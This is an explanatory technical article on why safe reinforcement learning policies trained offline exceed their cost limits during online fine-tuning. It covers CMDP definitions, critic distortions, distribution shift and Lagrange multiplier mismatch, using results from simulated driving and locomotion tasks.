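# Safety violations when offline-trained safe reinforcement learning policies are fine-tuned online

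## What is a safe policy, and what changes when it starts learning online?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot or a vehicle, by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, that measures harm or the risk of it, and searches for behaviour that scores well while keeping the cost low. Because errors made during trial and error can be harmful, researchers often train the program on recorded data before letting it learn from live interaction. The program can't cause a crash while it trains on recorded data, but it can during live learning, even if it kept its cost within bounds when live learning began.

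### A car on a circle

CarCircle, a simulated driving task that recurs throughout this literature, illustrates all the parts of the problem. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a four-wheeled car, based on MIT's race car, that must drive round a circle as fast as it can while staying in a lane between two boundaries. At every step the controller receives a state (eight numbers that describe the car's situation) and returns an action (two numbers, for speed and steering). The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and often a random one, which means it samples each action from a probability distribution. An episode is one run of the task and lasts 300 steps.

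Every step also produces a reward and a cost. The reward, which *OASIS* (2024) writes out for the whole family of Circle tasks, is

r = (x·v_y − y·v_x) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − ρ|) + r_robot

where (x, y) is the car's position measured from the centre, (v_x, v_y) its velocity, ρ the radius of the circle and r_robot a term specific to the vehicle. The numerator grows as the car moves faster around the centre, and the denominator grows as it strays from the line of the circle. The cost is simpler: 1 for each step on which |x| exceeds the boundary position, 0 otherwise. The boundaries cut across the circle. A car that follows the line faithfully therefore earns the most reward and also leaves its lane twice a lap, and a good policy has to give up some reward to stay inside.

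The standard formal statement of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write R(π) for the total reward that policy π earns in an episode on average, C(π) for its average total cost, and d for the cost limit. The task is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Both quantities are expectations, or averages over all the episodes the policy could produce, given random starting positions and random actions. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sets d at 20 in all ten of its test tasks. If each step outside the lane costs 1, a policy can spend 20 of its 300 steps there in every episode and still count as safe under this limit.

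Papers differ in how they add up costs. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the plain sum. Chen and colleagues define C(π) with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t so that later costs weigh less. With γ = 0.99, twenty steps outside the lane at the end of a 300-step episode add up to about 1.1 instead of 20, so a limit of 20 corresponds to 20 bad steps only under the plain sum.

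### Three meanings of "safe"

The CMDP's limit on expected cost is one way to define "safe". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven, and two of the others matter for what follows. One requires that the policy never enter an unsafe state. The other requires that the probability of an episode containing any unsafe state be at most some δ.

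These definitions of safety can disagree about which of two policies is safer. Suppose one driving policy stays in its lane in 19 episodes out of 20 and spends all 300 steps of the other episode outside it. If each step outside the lane has a cost of 1, the policy's expected cost is 300/20 = 15, which is under a limit of 20. But that one episode violates the rule against unsafe states, and the policy's 5% failure probability meets a cap of 10% but not a cap of 1%. A second policy that leaves the lane for exactly one step in every episode has an expected cost of only 1 but a failure probability of 100%. The second policy is therefore much safer by expected cost, but less safe by the probability of completing an episode without a violation.

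An inequality in the survey by Wachi and colleagues connects the two rankings. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of unsafe states, because every episode that contains one adds at least 1 to the count. An engineer who wants a failure probability of at most 5% can therefore guarantee it by limiting the expected cost to 0.05. A limit of 20 gives no information about the probability, which can never exceed 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable choice of cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. They add that many safety specifications in robotics, such as collision avoidance, are naturally probabilistic.

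Which meaning of safety is appropriate depends on what the cost measures. An average makes sense for fuel, wear or time spent near a boundary, because good days offset bad ones. It makes much less sense for hitting a pedestrian, which good days can't offset.

The rule against unsafe states is also hard to satisfy because a state can incur no cost and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car one metre inside its lane and heading outwards at full speed has incurred no cost, but no steering will keep it in the lane. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. They define the feasible set as the states from which at least one policy can avoid every later violation. A learner that aims for zero violations has to stay inside this smaller set, so it has to predict consequences several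 steps ahead. Recorded data can obscure the set's boundary. When people collect data on a real robot, they tend to stop it just before a collision, so the recording ends in a dangerous state that looks safe.

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) calls the zero-violation rule a hard constraint and the expected-cost limit a soft one, and uses the soft one. Chen and colleagues also use the soft constraint in their fine-tuning experiments. In such work, a policy is "safe" if its average episode cost is below a limit chosen by the experimenter.

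### Learning from a recording

Offline safe RL searches for such a policy without any live interaction. It learns from a fixed dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action an earlier controller took, the reward, the cost and the next state. The method doesn't require knowing which controllers produced the data. The dataset normally includes unsafe behaviour, which is useful because the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is hard to locate if no controller in the data ever crossed it.

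Most of the methods rely on critics, which are networks that predict the total future reward or cost of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Training moves each prediction towards the reward or cost recorded at that step plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Suppose the recording shows the car leaving its lane, at a cost of 1, and the cost critic predicts a further 4 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the target for the earlier prediction is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. Over many thousands of such adjustments, the predictions for earlier actions come to include the costs they led to late in the episode. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with a high predicted reward and an acceptable predicted cost.

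The critic can go wrong at the next state, because it has to evaluate the action the new policy would take there, and the recording may contain no example of that action. Its prediction for such an out-of-distribution action is a guess, and offline there is no way to check it by trying the action. Many offline methods therefore add a condition to the CMDP that keeps the new policy, π, close to the behaviour in the recording, π_β. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) writes this condition as D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε, where D is the distance between the two and ε is a small limit.

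Most of this research uses recordings from one public collection, the DSRL datasets, which Liu and colleagues assembled. The collection contains over 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks, largely from two suites. In Bullet Safety Gym, balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run or circle under cost limits. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the other suite, *Safety-Gymnasium*, whose tasks generally have longer episodes. Some later experiments instead use Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks.

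Offline training does not reliably produce a safe policy. Liu and colleagues ran seven offline methods on CarCircle, averaging over cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. Three kept the cost below the limit, and the worst of the other four reached 3.7 times the limit. Only one method stayed under the limit on average across all eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks. It was the simplest of the seven, and it imitates only the recorded episodes that were safe. Results also depend on the simulator. Several methods that met the limit in Bullet Safety Gym's Circle tasks exceeded it in Safety-Gymnasium's nearly identical ones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences in the length of the episodes and of the simulation steps.

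### Why let it go on learning?

One reason to continue training online is that recorded data limits what a policy can achieve. The imitation method that respected the limits also earned less reward than the best of its competitors. In Chen and colleagues' CarCircle experiment, the offline policy earned a reward of 265 at a cost of 14, below the limit of 20. After further training with live interaction, using their own method, the reward was 341 and the cost 19.5. Some offline policies instead need live training to bring their cost down. In CarRun, a task that rewards speed along a straight track, the same group's offline policy started at a cost of 72, against the limit of 20.

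The environment may also differ from the one where the data was collected. A new tyre, a heavier load or a different floor changes what an action does, and no dataset covers every case. Liu and colleagues list safe adaptation to new environments from a few live samples as an open problem.

The alternative is to train a policy entirely online, but this takes many live episodes and can still produce a less safe policy. Chen and colleagues tried it in BallCircle, the same circling task with a ball in place of the car. After 100 updates and 300 live episodes, the policy earned a reward of 171 at a cost of 89. Their offline policy earned 166 at a cost of 11 before any online training.

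Training therefore has two stages, pretraining on the recorded data and then online fine-tuning. In the second stage, the policy acts in the environment for a few episodes, and the transitions are stored in a replay buffer. The algorithm uses this buffer to update the critics and the policy, and the new policy collects the next batch. The simplest version is a warm start, which passes the pretrained policy and critics to an ordinary online algorithm without correction.

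When a policy moves from offline to online training, its objective can change along with the source of its data. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) gives an example. Offline, the policy maximises Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖², where Q is the reward critic and the second term penalises departures from the recorded action a. Online, the policy maximises Q alone, because the penalty could hinder adaptation. This example does not include a safety cost. In safe reinforcement learning, the online algorithm typically maximises predicted reward minus predicted cost, with the cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. In both cases, removing the penalty allows the policy to improve on the recorded behaviour, but also to try actions whose cost nobody has measured.

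### A safe result and a safe run

Fine-tuning produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_K, where π₀ is the pretrained policy and π_K is the last. The result is safe if the final policy meets the limit, C(π_K) ≤ d. The run is safe if every policy meets it, so that C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 0 to K. In simulation, the difference affects only how violations are recorded. On a physical machine such as a car, each intermediate policy controls the real vehicle, and a safe final policy doesn't undo damage caused by an earlier one.

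A policy can start and finish fine-tuning under its cost limit but far exceed it in between, so a final cost under the limit is no evidence of a safe run. Chen and colleagues warm-started a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, again with a limit of 20. The pretrained policy had a cost of 17. At update 800, after 2,400 live episodes, the cost was 180.5, nine times the limit. By update 4,000 it was 15.4. These are averages over five repetitions at two points in training, so they don't measure the total harm in between.

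Standard algorithms were not designed to close this gap. Xu and colleagues observe that policies trained with a Lagrange multiplier satisfy the limit only asymptotically, as training approaches its end, with no guarantee before then. They note in a footnote that this does not matter for offline RL, where training involves no interaction with the environment. It does matter for online fine-tuning, where the policy acts in the environment while it is still training. Mestres and colleagues similarly find that common constrained methods in general, despite their empirical success, do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

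Even a run that is safe in this sense can include unsafe episodes, because C(π_k) is only an average. Every policy in the sequence could behave like the driver who leaves the lane for one whole episode in twenty. The algorithm also never observes C(π_k) directly and has to estimate it from a handful of episodes. If it sampled three episodes from that driver, there would be about an 86% chance that none of them included a lane departure.

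Some researchers set stricter requirements. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), motivated by planetary exploration and healthcare, studies problems in which the constraint must hold with probability one even during training. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), which fine-tunes pretrained policies for robot manipulation, requires every state-action pair to be safe while the policy learns. In practice, it compares each pair's predicted cost with a threshold, so meeting the requirement depends on accurate predictions.

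## Why does a policy trained to be safe offline exceed its limit online?

Chen and colleagues tested warm starts on a range of simulated tasks. They pretrained most of the policies with Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), Xu and colleagues' offline method. They then used the pretrained policies to warm-start SAC-lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier for cost to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm. The table gives reward / cost, averaged over five random seeds, with the cost limit again at 20.

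| Task (offline method) | Before fine-tuning | After 20% of updates | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (CPQ) | 113 / 17 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 974 / 15.4 |
| CarCircle (CPQ) | 265 / 14 | 73 / 71.1 | 142 / 24.1 |
| BallCircle (CPQ) | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0 | 177 / 18.5 |
| BallRun (CPQ) | 262 / 3 | 346 / 22.1 | 132 / 23.0 |
| CarRun (CPQ) | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64.4 | 391 / 16.9 |
| AntCircle (CPQ) | 4.0 / 39 | 1.1 / 0 | 1.3 / 0 |
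| BallCircle (BEAR-lag) | 394 / 19 | 175 / 101.9 | 440 / 100.0 |
| CarRun (BEAR-lag) | 270 / 17 | 399 / 38.1 | 205 / 50.1 |

The last two rows replace CPQ with BEAR-lag, an older offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and handles cost with a Lagrange multiplier. Fine-tuning lasted 4,000 updates in HalfCheetah and AntCircle and 500 in the other tasks, with three live episodes per update. The middle column therefore shows the policy after 2,400 live episodes in those two tasks and 300 in the others.

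Chen and colleagues define cost with a discount factor, but the costs in the table must be plain sums, because a discounted total with γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step can't exceed 100. Each unit of cost is therefore one unsafe step. Their CarCircle episodes last 200 steps, so a cost of 71.1 means the car spent more than a third of the average episode outside its lane.

Warm starts failed in both HalfCheetah and CarCircle, where cost rose far above the limit, but reward moved in opposite directions. In HalfCheetah, reward rose along with cost, to 15 times its pretrained level, because reward in this task comes from running and cost from running too fast. In CarCircle, the policy lost almost three quarters of its reward while its cost rose fivefold.

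In BallCircle, the CPQ policy failed by being too cautious. After 300 live episodes its cost was zero, but it earned only a third of its pretrained reward, and it took the rest of the run to recover to roughly its starting level. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "inertia", where the cost stays well below the limit for a long time and the reward doesn't improve. In AntCircle, the cost also fell to zero and the policy lost most of its already small reward.

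The CPQ policies for CarRun and AntCircle were already over the limit before fine-tuning began. The other six policies started under it, but five of them had exceeded it after a fifth of the updates, and four were still above it at the end. Chen and colleagues describe the warm start as overly conservative, using BallCircle as their example, but exceeding the limit is the more common failure in their results.

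A warm start is deliberately minimal. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the same procedure as its "naive" baseline for measuring what each added component contributes. The pretrained policies may also have been weaker than offline training can produce, because Chen and colleagues mixed the public DSRL recordings with data from a random policy to control their quality. In BallCircle, they also trained a much better policy, with a reward of 446 at a cost of 6.

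### New states and untried actions

The pretrained policy reaches unfamiliar states as soon as it starts acting, because the recording contains only the states that earlier controllers reached and the new policy acts differently. Suppose most of the recorded cars circled at moderate speed and the new policy drives slightly faster. After a few steps, its car is further out and moving faster than any car in the recording. The policy network still returns an action, but it was not trained on any examples from states like this one. If the action is poor, the next state will be even less like those in the recording.

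Researchers call the gap between recorded and live state-action pairs distribution shift. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) measured it by training a generative model on the recorded data, then using the model to estimate the likelihood of both the recorded samples and those the pretrained agent gathered live. Yu and Zhang write in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that the shift causes large errors in the critic's training targets and "wipes out the good initial policy".

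Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, traced how this happens on a simulated kitchen task for a robot arm. They pretrained policies with three offline methods, then fine-tuned them on live data alone. All three policies got worse immediately, and two fell to a success rate of nearly 0% and never recovered. As the critics learned to fit the live data, their errors on it stayed small, but their errors on the recorded data grew. The less recorded data remained in training, the more those errors grew. Zhou and colleagues call an initial drop "unlearning" if training can still reverse it and "forgetting" if recovery is nearly impossible.

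CarCircle looks like a case of unlearning, since the policy's reward fell from 265 to 73 and recovered only to 142. Chen and colleagues also start the online stage with an empty replay buffer, as in the kitchen experiment. However, keeping the recorded data may not be enough to control cost. In four tasks they ran a version of SAC-lag with that data in its buffer, and its cost still went well over the limit.

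More recent papers still treat distribution shift as a central obstacle. Zu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Behavior-Adaptive Q-Learning*, attribute the poor performance of offline policies in changing environments to this shift and to unreliable predictions for unseen state-action pairs. Cai, Zhang and Wang, in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, say it causes instability when training combines recorded and live data. *From Static Constraints to Dynamic Adaptation*, which introduces a method called DARE, adds that the shift changes as fine-tuning proceeds. A live sample can closely resemble recorded behaviour, and a recorded one can suit the new policy, so an algorithm that treats all recorded samples cautiously and all live ones freely will misjudge some of both. DARE instead sorts samples by how well they match a model of the recorded behaviour. Its experiments used D4RL, a collection of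 tasks with rewards but no cost limits, so they can't show how much of a rise in cost comes from the shift.

Exploration also takes the policy outside the recorded data. SAC's objective rewards random behaviour, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. If each action has an independent 2% chance of falling outside the recorded range, a 200-step episode contains four such actions on average, and 98% of episodes contain at least one. Each can lead to a state that the recording doesn't cover, where the next action is less reliable too.

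The bonus is also the same for dangerous actions as for harmless ones. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, identify exploration that ignores cost as one of two reasons why off-policy algorithms break their cost limits. An off-policy algorithm, such as SAC, learns from a buffer of experience that earlier versions of the policy collected, which makes economical use of live samples. Some off-policy algorithms go beyond random variation and deliberately move the policy's average action, μ, to

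μ_explore = μ + η Σ ∇ₐQ_r^UB(s, a)

where Q_r^UB is an optimistic estimate of future reward, ∇ₐ its gradient with respect to the action, Σ the covariance of the policy's actions and η the step length. The formula moves the action in whichever direction might raise reward fastest. It contains no cost term, so in CarCircle it can point straight across a lane boundary.

### Learning about danger from mostly harmless data

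Safe exploration depends on the cost critic, but the recorded data contain few examples of danger for it to learn from. When Chen and colleagues plotted the states of one environment on a two-dimensional map, rewards covered the map evenly, while costs appeared as isolated points or small clusters. Most recorded state-action pairs have a cost of zero, so the pretrained cost critic predicts extremely low costs for most familiar actions.

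A low cost prediction would be correct for a policy that never entered an unsafe state, but the pretrained policies did incur some cost. If the BallCircle policy's cost of 11 fell evenly over its 200 steps, an accurate critic with γ = 0.99 would predict about 4.8 at the start of an episode. A critic that predicted almost nothing would miss this cost and any difference between actions that lead towards a boundary and those that lead away from it.

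The usual training objective does little to correct such a critic, because it minimises average squared error. Suppose 2% of recorded steps have a cost of 1 and the rest have none. A network that predicts an immediate cost of zero everywhere is right 98% of the time and has a mean squared error of only 0.02. Underestimating costs in this way would, on its own, make violations more likely, because the online algorithm isn't penalised for choosing actions whose predicted cost is close to zero. The caution in BallCircle requires a second distortion, which makes the critic predict high costs for everything outside the recorded data.

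### How CPQ makes unfamiliar actions look unsafe

Offline methods introduce this second distortion on purpose. CPQ treats every out-of-distribution action as unsafe. It trains the cost critic, Q_c, by minimising

E[(Q_c(s, a) − (c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)))²] − α E[Q_c(s, ã)]

The first term trains the critic as usual on the recorded transitions, with a′ drawn from the current policy. In the second term, ã is an out-of-distribution action in a recorded state. The minus sign makes the loss fall as the predicted cost of ã rises, so training pushes that prediction up, and the weight α sets how strongly.

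To find such actions, CPQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action, given its state, into a short code. Training keeps the code distributions of typical actions close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ samples several actions from its current policy, encodes them, and flags as out of distribution any whose code distribution is too far from the standard normal. If no sampled action is flagged, the second term is zero for that state. The weight α stops increasing once the predicted cost of the flagged actions exceeds a target, which Xu and colleagues set at 1.5 times the cost limit. With a limit of 20, the critic learns to predict a cost of at least about 30 for unfamiliar actions, whether or not they are dangerous.

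The inflated costs then affect the reward critic. If the predicted cost of the next action is above the limit, CPQ replaces the next state's predicted value with zero in the reward critic's training target. Suppose an action earns 1 immediately and leads to a state from which the policy would earn another 80. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. If the next action is unfamiliar, its inflated cost exceeds the limit and the target is just 1. CPQ therefore underestimates the reward available in unfamiliar regions as well as overestimating their cost.

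None of this need harm the offline policy, because CPQ uses the cost critic only as a pass/fail test. It maximises predicted reward over the actions whose predicted cost is within the limit, so all that matters is which side of the limit a prediction falls on. SAC-lag uses the same critic differently. It maximises

Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)

where Q_r is the reward critic and λ the Lagrange multiplier. Here the size of each prediction matters. Suppose two familiar actions have true costs of 2 and 12 and the critic predicts 5 and 3. Both pass CPQ's test, as they should with a limit of 20. But the cost term in SAC-lag's objective favours the second action, which is the more dangerous one.

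Xu and colleagues had already seen a version of this problem. They describe their cost critic as somewhat "distorted", with inflated predictions that can spread to actions near the edge of the recorded range. In preliminary experiments, they used this critic to update the policy through the weighted difference of reward and cost. This did not work well, so they replaced that update with the pass/fail test. A warm start from CPQ to SAC-lag reintroduces the weighted-difference update.

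The problem extends beyond CPQ. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) likewise combines a pessimistic cost critic with a requirement that the policy stay close to the recorded behaviour. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method for tasks without costs, is similarly pessimistic about reward. It lowers the predicted value of actions that have little support in the dataset (*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

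*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into two mismatches between the offline and online stages. An evaluation mismatch is a change in the rule for training the critic, and an improvement mismatch is a change in the rule for updating the policy. Switching from CPQ to SAC-lag involves both, because the cost critic's loss no longer includes a penalty and the policy update uses a weighted difference instead of a pass/fail test.

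Two accounts differ on whether a pessimistic critic's reward predictions fall or rise once live training begins. Zhou and colleagues found that they fall. The first live episodes contain unfamiliar state-action pairs, and the training targets for these pairs depend on predictions that offline training had pushed down. The low values then spread to the live pairs, which Zhou and colleagues call a "downward spiral". Luo and colleagues describe reward predictions that jump, especially for out-of-distribution actions, when fine-tuning drops the pessimistic penalty.

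Both studies concern reward, but each finding has a counterpart for cost. If inflated costs spread, a harmless action followed by an unfamiliar one gets a target of 0 + 0.99 × 30 = 29.7, which is above the limit. The policy would then revert to the most familiar behaviour, as in BallCircle. If the inflated costs collapse when the penalty disappears, the critic would start to predict low costs for unfamiliar actions before any live evidence shows that they are safe. The policy could then overshoot the limit, as in HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues did not track the cost critic's predictions through fine-tuning in a way that would show which of these happened.

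### Does the critic put actions in the right order?

They did measure how good the critics were when fine-tuning began. Policy updates depend mainly on which actions the critic rates above others, so Chen and colleagues compared rankings, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of state-action pairs and dᵢ is the difference between a pair's rank by predicted cost and its rank by actual cost. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For the actual cost, they ran the pretrained policy ten times from a chosen starting pair and averaged the totals. Some starting pairs came from the dataset, while others were random and so possibly out of distribution.

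Before any correction, the cost critic's correlation in BallCircle was −0.25 from random starts and 0.17 from dataset starts. In CarRun it was −0.24 and −0.43. The reward critic did no better, ranging from −0.11 to −0.51 across the same four conditions. CPQ deliberately distorts predictions from random starts, so a poor ranking there is unsurprising. The negative correlation from CarRun's dataset starts is more troubling because the critic trained on those pairs. It may also help explain why the CarRun policy was unsafe before fine-tuning, since CPQ's pass/fail test relies on the same predictions.

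If the critic's predicted costs are negatively correlated with actual costs, the safety term in the objective can push the policy towards more dangerous actions. Suppose three actions have actual costs of 5, 10 and 15, and the critic predicts 12, 9 and 4. An update that lowers predicted cost moves the policy towards the third action, which has the highest actual cost. When the measured cost rises above the limit, the algorithm increases the Lagrange multiplier, which strengthens the push. This continues until enough live data has corrected the critic.

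The published correlations don't establish that this happened. They compare pairs from many states, whereas a policy update compares actions within one state. A critic could rank states badly and still rank the actions in each state well, or the reverse. Most of the correlations are also weak. Chen and colleagues report them only for BallCircle and CarRun, but the CPQ policies exceeded the limit most in HalfCheetah and CarCircle. In CarRun, where the cost critic's ranking was worst, the warm start's cost fell from 72 to 64.4 and then to 16.9.

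### Which causes of rising cost have been shown?

Chen and colleagues combine the two distortions into one explanation. Estimated costs are close to zero for familiar actions and high for unfamiliar ones, so SAC-lag keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and misses reward elsewhere. This explanation fits BallCircle well, but it predicts costs that are too low, so it can't explain a cost of 180.5.

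Even for BallCircle, the reward critic seems to matter more than the cost critic. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues corrected only one critic before fine-tuning, by re-estimating it from the recorded data without the offline penalties. With only the cost critic corrected, BallCircle was still far too cautious, finishing with a reward of 64 at a cost of 5.3. With only the reward critic corrected, it finished with a reward of 365 at a cost of 11.2. If the inflated costs were the main obstacle, correcting them should have helped more. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) offers similar evidence from tasks without costs. It found that offline reward critics underestimate unfamiliar actions, while critics trained online rate familiar and unfamiliar actions more evenly and leave more room to explore.

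The same experiment provides the most direct evidence for one cause of rising cost. In CarRun, correcting only the reward critic sent the cost sharply above the limit. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent neglects cost when reward estimates are optimistic and cost estimates are too high. This seems inconsistent with SAC-lag's objective, in which overestimated costs should discourage risk. More plausibly, the cost critic ranked actions too poorly to separate dangerous ones from harmless ones, so the newly optimistic reward critic determined the policy's behaviour. The correlation of −0.43 is consistent with this, though no experiment tested it.

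Pessimism about unfamiliar actions also appears to keep cost down for as long as the pessimism lasts. The two BallCircle rows in the table share a task and an online algorithm, but cost fell to zero starting from CPQ, while it rose from 19 to about 100 and stayed there starting from BEAR-lag. BEAR-lag restricts the policy itself, and fine-tuning removes that restriction. The comparison isn't clean, because the two pretrained policies also differed in skill, with rewards of 394 and 166. Chen and colleagues report two further results that fit this explanation. Cost could spike early in fine-tuning after they corrected both critics, and it stayed above the limit when they started from critics that estimated the value of imitating the recorded behaviour, although they attribute the second result to unsafe behaviour in the recordings.

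Pretraining does not cause all of the overshoot. Policies that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch also had high early costs. In addition to the high cost in BallCircle, SAC-lag had costs of 75 in BallRun and 74 in CarRun after 300 live episodes. Costs in all three tasks later fell below the limit. Li and colleagues attribute such violations to exploration that ignores cost and to critics that underestimate it. The policy update favors actions with low predicted cost, so it also favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 20 and the critic's predictions vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten predictions will average about 12.3. If the policy moves to that action, the next training targets use 12.3 instead of 20, and the error spreads to earlier steps.

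Xu and colleagues guarded against a related effect offline, the overestimation of rewards, by training two reward critics and using the lower prediction. They didn't do the same for the cost critic because it would make the underestimation of costs worse. CPQ's inflated cost estimates also offer some protection, but only while they last, and SAC-lag's training does nothing to keep them inflated.

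In HalfCheetah and CarCircle, the same online algorithm produced much lower costs without pretraining. At the point where the warm-started policies had costs of 180.5 and 71.1, the policies trained from scratch had costs of 0 and 16.4. In HalfCheetah, this is probably because the policy trained from scratch could hardly run, so it couldn't exceed the speed limit. Its reward was 39, against 1,696 for the warm start. Pretraining may have made the violation possible by teaching the policy to run fast enough to break the limit.

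It is still unclear why those two warm starts exceeded the limit. In HalfCheetah, cost and reward rose together, which suggests that the algorithm put too little weight on cost when optimizing reward. In CarCircle, reward fell as cost rose, which looks more like the loss of pretrained skill that Zhou and colleagues observed.

The Lagrange multiplier may have contributed in both tasks. Chen and colleagues found that a well-chosen starting value improved the warm start, but not enough to make it perform well. They write in the main text that every baseline used their improved controller to adjust the multiplier afterwards, but in an appendix they write that the warm start did not. If the appendix is right, some of the overshoot in the table may come from a multiplier that adjusted slowly rather than from the critics.

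## Why does the weight on cost start out wrong, and how can it be corrected?

A warm start provides a policy and two critics, but SAC-lag also needs a starting value for the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much cost counts against reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that too small a multiplier allows violations during learning, while one that starts too large slows learning.

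### Where the multiplier comes from

The CMDP asks for the policy with the highest reward R(π) among those with C(π) ≤ d. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single quantity and have no means of handling a side condition. The Lagrangian method therefore moves the condition into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The worst case for each policy is the lowest L that any λ can produce. If the policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is under the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π). The policy with the best worst-case L is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit, which is the solution to the original problem.

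Algorithms search for this policy by alternating two kinds of step. They adjust the policy to raise L, then adjust λ to lower it. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), so a downhill step of size α gives

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)).

Researchers call this rule dual ascent. The multiplier rises while cost is above the limit, falls while cost is below it, and stays the same when cost equals the limit.

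When the multiplier λ is 0.65, the policy gains from one more unit of cost only if that unit brings more than 0.65 units of reward. The right λ is therefore the slope, at the cost limit, of the curve of best achievable reward against cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) plots this curve for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using policies trained on each task with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. In a circling task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it. In a task for a one-legged runner with a speed limit, it is steep below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A multiplier that suits one task or limit can therefore be badly wrong for another.

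When the policy is fixed, L is linear in λ, so solving for λ exactly after each policy update always gives an extreme value: zero if cost is under the limit, and the largest permitted value if it is over. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "bang-bang" response and proposes an altered objective whose best λ can lie in between. Dual ascent avoids the extremes by changing λ in small steps, but this makes correction slow when λ starts far from where it should be.

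### Why offline training supplies no starting value

Chen and colleagues use CPQ for most of their warm starts. This offline method chooses actions with a pass/fail test, so it has no cost multiplier to carry over to online fine-tuning.

BEAR-lag puts a multiplier on cost. Chen and colleagues report that in BallCircle this multiplier was about 1,500 at the end of offline training, whereas SAC-lag needed only about 0.65 online. They call this the Lagrange multiplier mismatch.

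One reason for the mismatch is that the offline multiplier was learned for a different problem. An offline method of this type has to keep cost under the limit and also stay close to the recorded behaviour. Xu and colleagues point out that these goals can conflict when the recording contains unsafe actions. Suppose every policy close enough to the recording has a predicted cost of at least 25, against a limit of 20. The excess never drops below 5, so dual ascent keeps raising λ throughout training. The final value then depends on how long training ran and is a poor guide to the exchange rate between reward and cost. Chen and colleagues don't report how BEAR-lag's multiplier reached 1,500, so this is only a possible explanation for that value.

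Offline training also can't measure the policy's cost, so it has to adjust λ using predictions of that cost, and any error in the predictions carries over to λ. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier method for making four such estimates in every round, because their errors can compound across rounds.

### Are 1,500 and 0.65 on the same scale?

The first figure is about 2,300 times the second, but that ratio means little unless both algorithms measure λ in the same units. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the example of multiplying every reward in a task by ten, which leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier ten times larger.

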